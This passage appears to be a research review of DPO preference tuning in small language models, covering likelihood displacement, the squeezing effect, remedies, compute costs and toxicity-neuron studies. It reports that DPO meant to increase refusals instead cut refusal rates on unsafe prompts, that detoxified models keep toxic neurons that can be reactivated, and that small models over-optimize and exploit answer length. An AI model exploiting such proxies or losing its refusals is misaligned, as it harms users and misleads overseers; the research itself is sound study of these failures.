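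| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", "maybe", "no", "never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants of the chosen word, such as the same word with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words that mean the opposite. The results were similar without the SFT stage, and also with IPO, which uses a finite target to limit the gap between the two answers but does not control where their probability goes.

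The explanation lies in how a model turns text into probabilities. It first computes a vector $h$ for the text so far, the hidden embedding. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_z$, and the inner product of the two is the token's logit, its score before normalization. Training on a one-token pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. Apart from a shift common to all other tokens, their log-probabilities then change in proportion to

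$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$$

These vectors encode meaning partly in their direction. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, and subtracting one from the other can give a vector that points closer to "Yes" than to "No".

Suppose the vectors have a single coordinate: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". "No" minus "Never" is −1, so a step of size one raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers those of "No" and "Never" by 1 and 2. If "Yes", "No" and "Never" start with probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, two such steps raise "Yes" to 0.76 and lower "No" to 0.24. The loss has still fallen, because "No" is now 63 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times.

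Real embeddings have thousands of coordinates, but Razin and colleagues proved that the same kind of term governs the general one-token case. The larger the inner product between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors, the more this term lowers the chosen token's probability. Their proof treats each hidden embedding as a free parameter and covers only the direction of change at a given moment, so the result needed testing on real training runs.

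### A similarity score for whole answers

For answers of more than one token, the hidden embeddings at every position matter too. Razin and colleagues condensed this into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\|S_w\|^2,\qquad S_w=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}},\quad S_l=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_l|}h_{x,\,y_{l,<k}}$$

$S_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $S_l$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset, with no training.

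To test it, they ranked the pairs in two chat datasets by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and ran DPO on each group separately. On the UltraFeedback dataset, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much the likelihood of the chosen answers fell, for all three models. The chosen answers in the lowest-scoring groups became more likely. Two simpler measures, edit distance (how many changes turn one text into the other) and the similarity of the last hidden embeddings, did not predict the falls in likelihood.

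The score also depends on length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. If every hidden embedding were the same vector of length one, the score would be $|y_w|(|y_l|-|y_w|)$. A chosen trace of 3,000 tokens and a rejected trace of 5,000 would then score 6 million, and swapping the lengths would give −10 million. A length-normalized version replaces each sum with an average, so both scores would be zero.

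### The refusal experiment

Full answers can go wrong in the same way as "No" and "Never". Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used DPO to try to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred answer.

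After training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off, in which a model becomes less cautious as it becomes more useful, does not explain the drop.

For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training on only the pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training on only the pairs with two non-refusals. Both kinds of pairs tended to have higher length-normalized CHES scores than pairs with one answer of each type. When Razin and colleagues kept just the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell when they kept more.

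Preference pairs built from a checker's correctness labels never contain two correct answers, which is the kind of pair that caused the problem here. But a correct and an incorrect solution can still have similar embeddings, because they use the same quantities in the same order and often the same words.

### The squeezing effect

Another explanation is the squeezing effect, which Ren (2025) describes in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* and identified in joint work with Danica Sutherland. Lowering a rejected token's log-probability reduces its logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to how likely that other token already is. The most likely of these other tokens gets the largest increase. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the less likely tokens can become even less likely although their logits rose slightly.

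Suppose four tokens have the probabilities in the second column below. The third column shows the result of one step of size one that only pushes the rejected token down.

| Token | Before | Rejected token pushed down | Chosen token also pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.753 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.141 |
| Chosen | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.102 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

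The rejected token had a probability of only 0.01. The most likely token gained 0.09, nearly all of it from the other two tokens. One of those was the chosen token, which lost half its probability. The effect is stronger when the rejected token was already unlikely and when the distribution already has a sharp peak.

DPO's gradient weight does not prevent this at the start of training, because it is 0.5 for every pair, however unlikely the rejected answer is. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, also attributes squeezing to these unlikely rejected answers, or "easy negatives", for which the loss is small but the gradient on the rejected answer stays disproportionately large.

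Ren tracked the probabilities of many texts while training language models of up to about 3 billion parameters on chat data. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers, paraphrases of both and random strings of words all became less likely. The sequence made of the model's top token at each position of the chosen answer became more likely, and its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. That sequence need not be a sensible answer, and a model that puts so much probability on its top tokens is prone to repeating itself.

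Razin and colleagues objected that squeezing alone cannot explain the results on single prompts, because DPO also pushes the chosen token up in the same step. For one-token answers and a fixed hidden embedding, the changes to the other logits cancel exactly. As the last column of the table shows, the chosen logit rises, the rejected one falls and the rest stay the same, so the chosen token always becomes more likely.

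Ren accepts the calculation but replies that the cancellation is exact only at the first token. After that, the two answers have different preceding text, so the pushes no longer cancel exactly. In a toy model with a 16-word vocabulary, training on random chosen and rejected sequences of equal length made the distributions more peaked, while training on the chosen sequences alone flattened them. Ren also argues that the rejected answers in all the other pairs slightly lower each chosen answer's probability, and that these effects add up over an epoch.

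The two accounts can both be right, but they differ on which pairs are risky. Under the CHES account, a pair is risky when its answers resemble each other, and under the squeezing account, when its rejected answer is improbable. A small model's own wrong rollout is probable but may closely resemble its correct one, while a wrong answer from another model may be distinct but improbable. In the refusal experiment, displacement was severe even though the answers were on-policy, which suggests that on-policy data are not enough to prevent displacement. This result does not refute Ren's squeezing account, though, because the pairs stay fixed while training makes their rejected answers less likely.

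### Does limited capacity cause displacement?

Tajwar and colleagues suggested in 2024 that likelihood displacement comes from limited model capacity or from training on many examples at once. If capacity were the main cause, models of 1 to 4 billion parameters would be especially prone to it.

The one-prompt experiments of Razin and colleagues count strongly against limited capacity as the explanation. Ranking one token above another for a single prompt does not strain the capacity of a model with 1 billion parameters, let alone 8 billion. The falls in the preferred answer's probability also did not shrink with model size. Llama-3-8B had the largest single fall, and in the refusal experiment its refusal rate dropped by 41.0 percentage points, compared with 25.7 for Gemma. Because the models come from different families with different training data, these results don't show that displacement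 is worse in larger models, but they do show that it can happen without a shortage of capacity.

A small model's limited capacity could still make displacement worse. Razin and colleagues proved for one-token answers that training on pairs from other prompts can lower a chosen answer's probability, and that the effect's size depends on the inner product between the prompts' hidden embeddings. A small model has fewer dimensions in which to separate similar problems, and a narrow dataset such as GSM8K consists of similar problems. The link to capacity is only a plausible guess, and testing it would require training several sizes of one model family on the same pairs and recording CHES scores and log-probabilities for each.

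### Solutions that share most of their text

Two rollouts for the same mathematics problem often begin with the same text. The log-probabilities of this shared opening are identical, so they cancel in the DPO margin and training does not directly make the opening more or less likely. With a length-normalized loss, they cancel only if the rollouts are equally long. If the chosen rollout has 3,000 tokens and the rejected one 5,000, each token of the opening is weighted by 1/3,000 in the chosen rollout and 1/5,000 in the rejected one, so training makes the opening more likely. If the chosen rollout is longer, training makes the opening less likely.

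Shared text after the first difference causes more trouble. In the cookie problem from GSM8K, a correct solution might say that a batch has 24 cookies and a wrong one might say 12, after which both continue with the same words. Suppose the next word has a probability of 0.9 after the correct number and 0.6 after the wrong one. Raising its log-probability in the chosen answer pushes its logit up by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Lowering it in the rejected answer pushes the logit down by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the network represents the two contexts almost identically, both pushes act on nearly the same logit and the net effect is −0.3. The word becomes less likely in the correct solution too, even though it wasn't an error in either one. This happens whenever the model gives the shared word a higher probability after the correct number than after the wrong one.

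Pal and colleagues analysed such pairs, which differ in a single token, in 2024 and proposed DPO-Positive as a remedy. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference model:

$$m_{\text{DPOP}}=\beta\Big[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)-\lambda\max\big(0,\,-\Delta(y_w)\big)\Big]$$

In the earlier worked pair, the log-ratios were −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one. With β = 0.1 and λ = 50, the penalty lowers the margin from 0.5 to −4.5 and raises the loss from 0.474 to 4.51. While the penalty applies, the upward push on the chosen answer is 51 times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one.

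Trace length also affects this method. If every token of the chosen answer loses 0.001 in log-probability, the penalty with these settings is 0.25 for 50 tokens and 25 for 5,000. A value of λ that corrects real displacement in short answers would also heavily penalize tiny per-token drops in long traces.

Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict displacement, but they measured it on chat data, where two answers to a prompt usually differ throughout. Their result is weak evidence about pairs of solutions that differ by one wrong number, so it does not necessarily contradict Pal and colleagues.

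Closer evidence comes from Ren, although it concerns GRPO instead of DPO. In one example, the question is how many primes below 30 are also odd, and the answer is 9. The wrong rollout correctly lists all ten primes, so penalizing the whole rollout also penalizes a list that is needed for a correct solution. Ren took 40 problems from the MATH dataset, sampled eight rollouts for each and applied one large update. For most problems, the correct rollouts gained much more probability when the update ignored the wrong ones than under standard GRPO.

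Dropping the wrong rollouts would discard information about errors. Ren instead scored each token in a wrong rollout by how closely its gradient resembles those of tokens in the correct rollouts, and reduced the penalty on the most similar tokens. This improved average scores on mathematics benchmarks for several small Qwen2.5 models. DPO applies one weight to a whole answer, so sparing the sound steps in a rejected answer would require changing the loss.

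### Remedies

The simplest remedy adds an SFT term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, a 2024 method for reasoning tasks, adds an SFT term with weight α to the DPO loss. At the start of training with β = 0.1, DPO pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down with a weight of 0.05 each, so α = 0.05 doubles the upward push. The DPO weight shrinks as the margin grows, but the SFT weight stays the same. At a margin of 5, which long traces reach after a shift of 0.01 per token, the SFT term has about 75 times the weight of the DPO term. From then on, training is close to plain SFT on the chosen traces.

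In the refusal experiment, the SFT term kept refusal rates from falling in both the 2-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models. Razin and colleagues report that filtering by CHES score raised the rates further than the SFT term did. But filtering 5,000 pairs down to 5% leaves only 250, which may be too few to learn anything about mathematics.

Using the score to choose pairs, as Razin and colleagues suggest for pools of candidate answers, might waste less data than using it to discard them. A problem with two correct and six wrong rollouts has 12 possible pairs, and the one with the lowest score could go into the dataset. This would require only a pass over the rollouts, but it might also select pairs that differ more in style than in reasoning. The experiments on refusals don't show whether this would improve accuracy.

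Ren proposes running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. That makes the rejected answers more likely, so pushing them down during DPO causes less squeezing. Ren compared this with ordinary SFT on the chosen answers, using identical DPO training after each, and had ChatGPT and Claude 3 judge the resulting chat answers.

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate judged by ChatGPT | Win rate judged by Claude 3 |
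|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The modified model was slightly worse before DPO and better after it, though the size of the improvement varied by judge and some repetitive output remained. Ren considers the method generally safe if the rejected answer is only slightly worse than the chosen one, which is often the case in chat data. The method is riskier when the rejected answer is a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, because SFT would teach the model to make the error and DPO would then have to undo it. Ren's alternative, SFT on a varied set of valid answers, avoids this. Both steps are less necessary when the rejected answers come from the model's own rollouts, since those answers start out reasonably likely.

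### Why the downward push may still be useful

These remedies limit or offset the effect of pushing down the probability of rejected answers. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a possible reason not to weaken that push too much. They split the DPO gradient into the part that raises the probability of chosen answers and the part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. They then collected the fully trained model's answers to held-out prompts and measured, at the saved checkpoints, whether each part was moving the model towards or away from those answers.

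Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback. For new prompts from the same dataset, the upward part contributed most to moving the model towards its final answers. For prompts from a different dataset about similar tasks, the upward part contributed more early in training, and the downward part contributed more later. With Qwen3-1.7B, too, the downward part had a sustained effect of this kind only late in training. They suggest that lowering rejected answers may therefore help DPO generalize to unfamiliar prompts.

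The measurement shows how a model arrived at its final answers, but not how good they were. Two further experiments tested quality. In the first, removing the downward part early in training or the upward part late in training lowered the model's win rate, so each part was useful even when it pointed away from the final answers. In the second, a modified DPO that gradually shifts weight from the upward part to the downward part beat standard DPO on a chat benchmark, for both small models and for Llama-3-8B.

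That schedule is almost the opposite of adding an SFT term, whose relative weight grows as training proceeds. Both could help in their own settings, since the schedule is meant to improve chat quality on new prompts and the SFT term is meant to reduce displacement. For reasoning, Wang and colleagues tested only changes to GRPO, including one that improved Qwen3-0.6B on MATH-500. It is still unclear whether a late downward push would help a small model apply what it learns from DPO on one kind of mathematics problem to another.

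## Experiments on a single small model

Finding out whether a late downward push helps on mathematics, or whether displacement depends on capacity, requires training runs, and usually many of them. How many a team can do depends mostly on the size of the model.

### What a DPO run costs

In the usual setup, each parameter takes 2 bytes of memory for the weight and 2 for its gradient. The optimizer, normally Adam, adds 12 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients. DPO also keeps the frozen reference model in memory, at 2 bytes per parameter.

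| | Bytes per parameter | 1.5 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 3 GB | 140 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 3 GB | 140 GB |
| Optimizer states | 12 | 18 GB | 840 GB |
| Frozen reference | 2 | 3 GB | 140 GB |
| Total | 18 | 27 GB | 1,260 GB |

An H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory. The smaller model fits on one, with 53 GB left for the intermediate results of the computation. The larger one needs 16 GPUs, not counting intermediate results. To save memory, a team can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, since that model never changes, and store two numbers per pair. With LoRA, the frozen original weights can also serve as the reference, and only the small added weights need gradients and optimizer states.

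Long traces require extra memory, and using a smaller model does not reduce it. At every position, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two traces of 5,000 tokens each, that makes 1.5 billion scores. At 4 bytes each, they take up 6 GB unless the software processes them in pieces.

Compute time differs even more than memory between model sizes. Tülu 3's DPO stage took 80 GPU-hours at 8 billion parameters (10 hours on 8 H100s) and 1,216 at 70 billion (19 hours on 64 H100s). If GPU-hours scaled in proportion to parameter count, the same stage would take about 15 GPU-hours at 1.5 billion. A team could then try every combination of four learning rates and four values of β, with three random seeds each, in 48 runs totaling 720 GPU-hours. At 70 billion, a single run takes well over 720 GPU-hours, and all 48 would take about 58,000.

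Saved checkpoints are cheaper too. A hundred copies of the weights take 300 GB at 1.5 billion parameters and 14 terabytes at 70 billion.

### The first DPO experiments

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 with sweeps on small models. They tested it on three tasks, using models of at most about 6 billion parameters.

For the first task, GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) continued film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and scored the results. Rafailov and colleagues made 22 training runs with several methods and settings, and plotted the average reward against the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO (proximal policy optimization, then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm) that received the classifier's scores directly. With exact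 optimization, DPO could not have beaten this version of PPO, so the result probably reflects how well each method optimized in practice.

The second task was summarizing Reddit posts, with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. In direct comparisons, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. Further SFT on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve the results, which suggests that the rejected summaries helped. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

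In the third task, Pythia-2.8B answered users' requests. No SFT model existed for this data, so Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the chosen answers. The DPO model then performed about as well as sampling 128 answers to each request and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest, which takes far more compute.

None of these experiments used problems with a single right answer. The film reviews came closest because a classifier scored them, but it rated how positive they were, not whether they were correct. Rafailov and colleagues also barely tuned β for the summaries, and they left much larger models to future work. The later advice for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters therefore extended a method first tested mostly on smaller models.

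### GPT-2 on a question with two answers

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, mainly to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. They trained on 283,011 question pairs and tested on 40,430 others. For DPO, the correct label was the chosen answer and the wrong label the rejected one.

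| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

DPO after a full SFT stage added 0.18 points, or about 73 questions out of 40,430. The choice of test questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.15 points, although comparing models on the same questions reduces that noise. Feng and Yang ran each setting once, picked the best epoch using the same questions they report scores on, and say the differences are not statistically meaningful.

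Their search over settings also casts doubt on the gain from DPO. Starting from the same SFT checkpoint, they tried three values of β, and all three runs scored between 89.69% and 89.75%, slightly below the SFT model. One of those runs used the same β and learning rate as the run that later reached 90.05%. These two runs may have differed in length, but the 0.3-point gap between them is larger than the gain from DPO.

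Repeating the runs with different seeds could settle this with little compute. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across seeds, each method would need about 22 runs for a difference of 0.18 points to be two standard errors from zero. An SFT epoch took about 7 minutes on one H100. If DPO epochs take as long, 22 runs with ten epochs of SFT and six of DPO would need about 41 GPU-hours, half of what a single DPO run used at 8 billion parameters.

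Even a firm result would say little about reasoning, because with two labels DPO is almost the same thing as SFT. Feng and Yang's model outputs two probabilities that add up to one. Let $z$ be the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. The probability of the correct label is then $\sigma(z)$. The DPO loss that they give leaves out the reference model, so the two losses are

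$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\log\sigma(z),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta z)$$

The SFT and DPO losses here differ only in the factor β, which changes how much weight each example gets in the gradient. An example that the model gets badly wrong ($z=-5$) has about 148 times the weight of one that it gets clearly right ($z=5$) under SFT, but only 2.7 times under DPO with their β of 0.2. Likelihood displacement cannot happen here, because there is no third answer to receive the probability. It is therefore unsurprising that DPO without any SFT came within half a point, which Feng and Yang attribute to the similarity of the two signals. The losses differ much more on a mathematics problem with thousands of possible traces.

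The amount of data mattered far more than the choice of loss. With SFT alone, accuracy rose from 78.7% on 2,830 examples to 83.9% on ten times as many and 88.7% on the full set. Training for more epochs on a small set did not make up for having less data. In about 29 minutes of training, four epochs on the full set reached 87.94%, while twenty epochs on a tenth of it reached about 83.9%.

Feng and Yang's second task was closer to ordinary text generation. GPT-2 read the first three lines of a Shakespeare sonnet and wrote the other eleven, which were scored against the original using chrF, a measure of overlapping character sequences. The original lines were the chosen answer and the model's own attempt was the rejected one. DPO raised the score by 0.19 points with 97 pairs from the sonnets used for SFT, and by 0.28 points with 65 pairs from other sonnets. Adding more rejected attempts for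 those same 65 sonnets, for 325 pairs in total, brought no gain, and the best checkpoint was the one before DPO started. The SFT model's score varied with a standard deviation of 0.28 points across 20 sampling seeds. Because the development set had only 12 sonnets and chrF rewards matching Shakespeare's text, this experiment can hardly show whether the poems got better.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

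A larger difference in the Quora experiment came from which weights the training changed.

| | SFT | SFT, then DPO | Gain from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.87% | 90.05% | 0.18 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 87.70% | 88.48% | 0.78 |
| Advantage of full fine-tuning | 2.17 | 1.57 | |

DPO improved results more under LoRA, where SFT had left more errors to correct. This fits the idea that DPO helps more when SFT leaves more room for improvement, although the LoRA results also come from single runs. Full fine-tuning with SFT alone still scored 1.39 points higher than LoRA with both SFT and DPO.

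Some of LoRA's deficit may come from the settings. After three epochs, accuracy was 85.67% at rank 4, 86.34% at rank 8 and 85.15% at rank 16. Feng and Yang suggest that the additional parameters at rank 16 had not trained for long enough. The scaling may also have contributed. Their version of LoRA multiplies its additions to the weights by α/r, where r is the rank, and they kept α at 16. The multiplier therefore fell from 4 at rank 4 to 1 at rank 16 while the learning rate stayed the same, so the sweep changed the effective step size along with the rank.

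The result also may not carry over to a reasoning model. GPT-2 had to learn the Quora task almost from nothing, which probably takes larger changes to the weights than bringing out a skill learned in pretraining. The 8-billion-parameter model that reached 91% on GSM8K by training 13 parameters is an extreme example of bringing out such a skill. A 1-billion-parameter model learning to reason from distilled traces could be closer to either case.

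LoRA did not speed up training either. Compute, not memory, limited the speed on an H100, and full fine-tuning of 124 million parameters needs only about 2 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer states. But at 4 billion parameters, towards the upper end of the small range, full DPO with a reference model takes 72 GB by the arithmetic above, which leaves only 8 GB on an 80 GB card for the traces. A team with one GPU may then need LoRA even if it lowers accuracy.

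### Looking at individual neurons

A small model also lets researchers examine all of its parts. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-2 Medium, with about 355 million parameters, to find out how DPO makes a model less toxic. The model has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. Every neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. When the model's internal state is $x$, the neuron adds

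$$f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

to it. The key vector and the activation function $f$ determine how strongly the neuron fires, and the value vector determines which words become more likely when it does.

Lee and colleagues first trained a simple classifier, or probe, to recognize toxic comments from the model's internal state. The probe gave them a direction that represents toxicity, and they identified the neurons whose value vectors lie closest to it. Many of these vectors promote swear words or insults. They then ran DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, with GPT-2's ordinary continuation as the chosen answer and a continuation they had steered towards toxicity as the rejected one. The validation loss leveled off after about 6,000 pairs.

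On 1,199 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, DPO reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. It barely changed the weights. Every set of parameters, including the value vectors that promote insults, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the neurons with those value vectors fired less often, because many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the model's internal state away from the region that activates them. To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues took the trained model and multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, which made them fire more easily. Toxicity returned to 0.458, so DPO had taught the model to bypass the toxic behaviour without removing the means of producing it.

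The experiment with seven neurons shows that they can bring toxicity back, but not that DPO reduced toxicity by quieting such neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that second claim in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, using GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. In each model before DPO, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and left all the other neurons alone. If those neurons accounted for DPO's effect, toxicity should have fallen nearly as far as it does with DPO.

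| Model | Before DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |

Most of the effect came from elsewhere. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons pushed less in the toxic direction and the rest pushed more, with a small net reduction. Some of the helpful changes came from neurons that point away from toxicity becoming more active. When Yang and colleagues changed all the neurons that had moved in the helpful direction, toxicity fell below the DPO result in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close to it in the other two models. This result is partly built into the test, which leaves out the neurons that moved the other way. The weaker conclusion, that the effect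 is spread over many neurons, seems well supported.

The toxicity findings apply only loosely to reasoning. Toxicity depends heavily on single words, and one direction in the model's internal state captures much of it. But whether a line of algebra is wrong depends on the lines before it, so a single direction for "wrong" may not exist. The finding that small, scattered changes to the weights can reroute behaviour is more likely to apply to reasoning. It would be consistent with DPO changing how often a small model uses methods it already has, but neither study tested a skill that the model lacked.

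### What one size leaves open

Feng and Yang conclude from the sonnets that preference tuning becomes effective only when the model and the dataset are large enough. Their experiments never varied model size, so they cannot support that part of the conclusion. The toxicity results are also evidence against the conclusion, because DPO more than halved the toxicity of a 355-million-parameter model with about 6,000 pairs. That model had no SFT stage to reduce its toxicity before DPO, whereas on the Quora task SFT had already used the same labels. A small gain from DPO after strong SFT on one model could mean that small models benefit little from DPO, or that any model would benefit little after such SFT.

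Studying a single model size can also give a misleading picture of how DPO works. In GPT-2, toxic neurons account for about a quarter of DPO's effect, ten times their share in Gemma-2-2B. Mistral-7B's share lies between the two, so the share does not simply fall with size. Since the four models come from different families, their architecture and training data may explain more of these differences than their size does.

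Model suites remove some of these differences. A suite is a set of models of several sizes that share one training recipe, with checkpoints saved during training. The best known is Pythia, released in 2023 by the research group EleutherAI, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. It is now a poor base for reasoning experiments. According to *Olmicro* (2026), a Korean summary of a newer suite's technical report, even the largest Pythia model solves under 5% of GSM8K. At a 5% solve rate, eight rollouts per problem would include a correct one for at most about a third of the problems, and the others would yield no on-policy preference pair. Pythia also has a context window of only 2,048 tokens, too few for most long reasoning traces.

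The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the newer suite, Olmicro, on 30 November 2026. It has five models, with 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. All can read up to 64,000 tokens. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that pretraining the smallest takes about a day on eight GPUs (roughly 190 GPU-hours) and training the largest takes about a week on 128 (roughly 21,500 GPU-hours). A trend line through the four smaller models predicted the largest one's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points. The release includes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints and, according to *Olmicro*, optimizer states, so that others can resume training from any stage.

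With Olmicro, researchers could run DPO on the same pairs at five model sizes and record where the probability moves. The results would be harder to interpret because the amount of pretraining text grows in proportion to model size, which makes the effects of capacity and pretraining hard to separate. Four-fifths of the layers are also of a recurrent type that most current small models lack, which further complicates interpretation. The 2.7-billion-parameter model is weaker in mathematics than the similar-sized Qwen2.5 3B, though it reached 77.3% on MATH-500 after Ai2 trained it further with SFT and reinforcement learning. Ai2 has released only the base models, so researchers would have to run the SFT stage before studying DPO on them.

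Other small models have already been through DPO. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public versions of OLMo-2-1B before and after SFT, DPO and RLVR, and *Coopshift* (2026) lists the same for SmolLM2-1.7B up to DPO. Researchers can use these to measure what DPO changed without training anything, but each version comes from a single run. Most replication across seeds covers only pretraining, and on older models. For example, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) describes five copies each of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, trained at Stanford, that differ only in the seed. Running the same DPO stage on all ten would show how much its effect depends on the pretraining seed, but GPT-2 is too weak at mathematics for this to test reasoning.

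## Experiments that vary the size of the model

Few studies apply one DPO recipe to several sizes of the same model family. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews research on how alignment changes with scale and finds that most comparisons cover only two to five sizes. The review relies on a single study from 2024 for over-optimization under DPO and similar losses.

### Over-optimization in three Pythia models

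In that study, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Each model went through SFT and then one epoch on about 92,000 preference pairs, with the same batch size and learning rate at every size. They tried seven values of β with each of three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. The SLiC loss stops pushing a pair apart once its margin reaches a fixed value. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

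With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. The decline often began early. In the runs with the loosest constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter model wrote its best summaries after a quarter of the epoch, and further training made its summaries worse.

Rafailov and colleagues described the hump with a formula from earlier work on reinforcement learning. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, quality follows

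$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. This formula halved the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a peak followed by a decline, but not this particular formula.

At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference model than the two larger models did, reached lower win rates, and showed signs of over-optimization almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimization, and with IPO it showed almost none.

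One possible reason is that DPO uses a single network as both the policy and the reward model. Canale cites earlier work on reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, where larger reward models gave better results but policy size made little difference. With DPO, a smaller policy is also a smaller implicit reward model, so it may misjudge more answers that the pairs do not cover. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) points to another cause, the policy's gradual drift away from the distribution of answers that produced the pairs. If that is right, a small model would suffer more because it drifts further.

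Model size may not account for all of these differences. Rafailov and colleagues used the same learning rate for every size, and tuning it for each one might have narrowed the differences. They found a similar rise and fall with Gemma-2-2B on dialogue data, so the decline is not limited to Pythia or to summaries. But they tested Gemma at only one size, and neither task had a single right answer.

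### Length, implicit rewards and falling likelihoods

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much the models relied on answer length. They sampled summaries from each trained model and fitted a line relating each summary's length to its log-ratio. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger models. At every size, it also explained more when a tight constraint kept the policy close to the reference model. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity, or limited freedom to move away from the reference model, relies on simple features of the data.

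This could matter for reasoning, because small models may be more prone to lowering the loss through differences in trace length instead of better reasoning. Correcting for length may not be enough. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, over-optimization continued and may have worsened.

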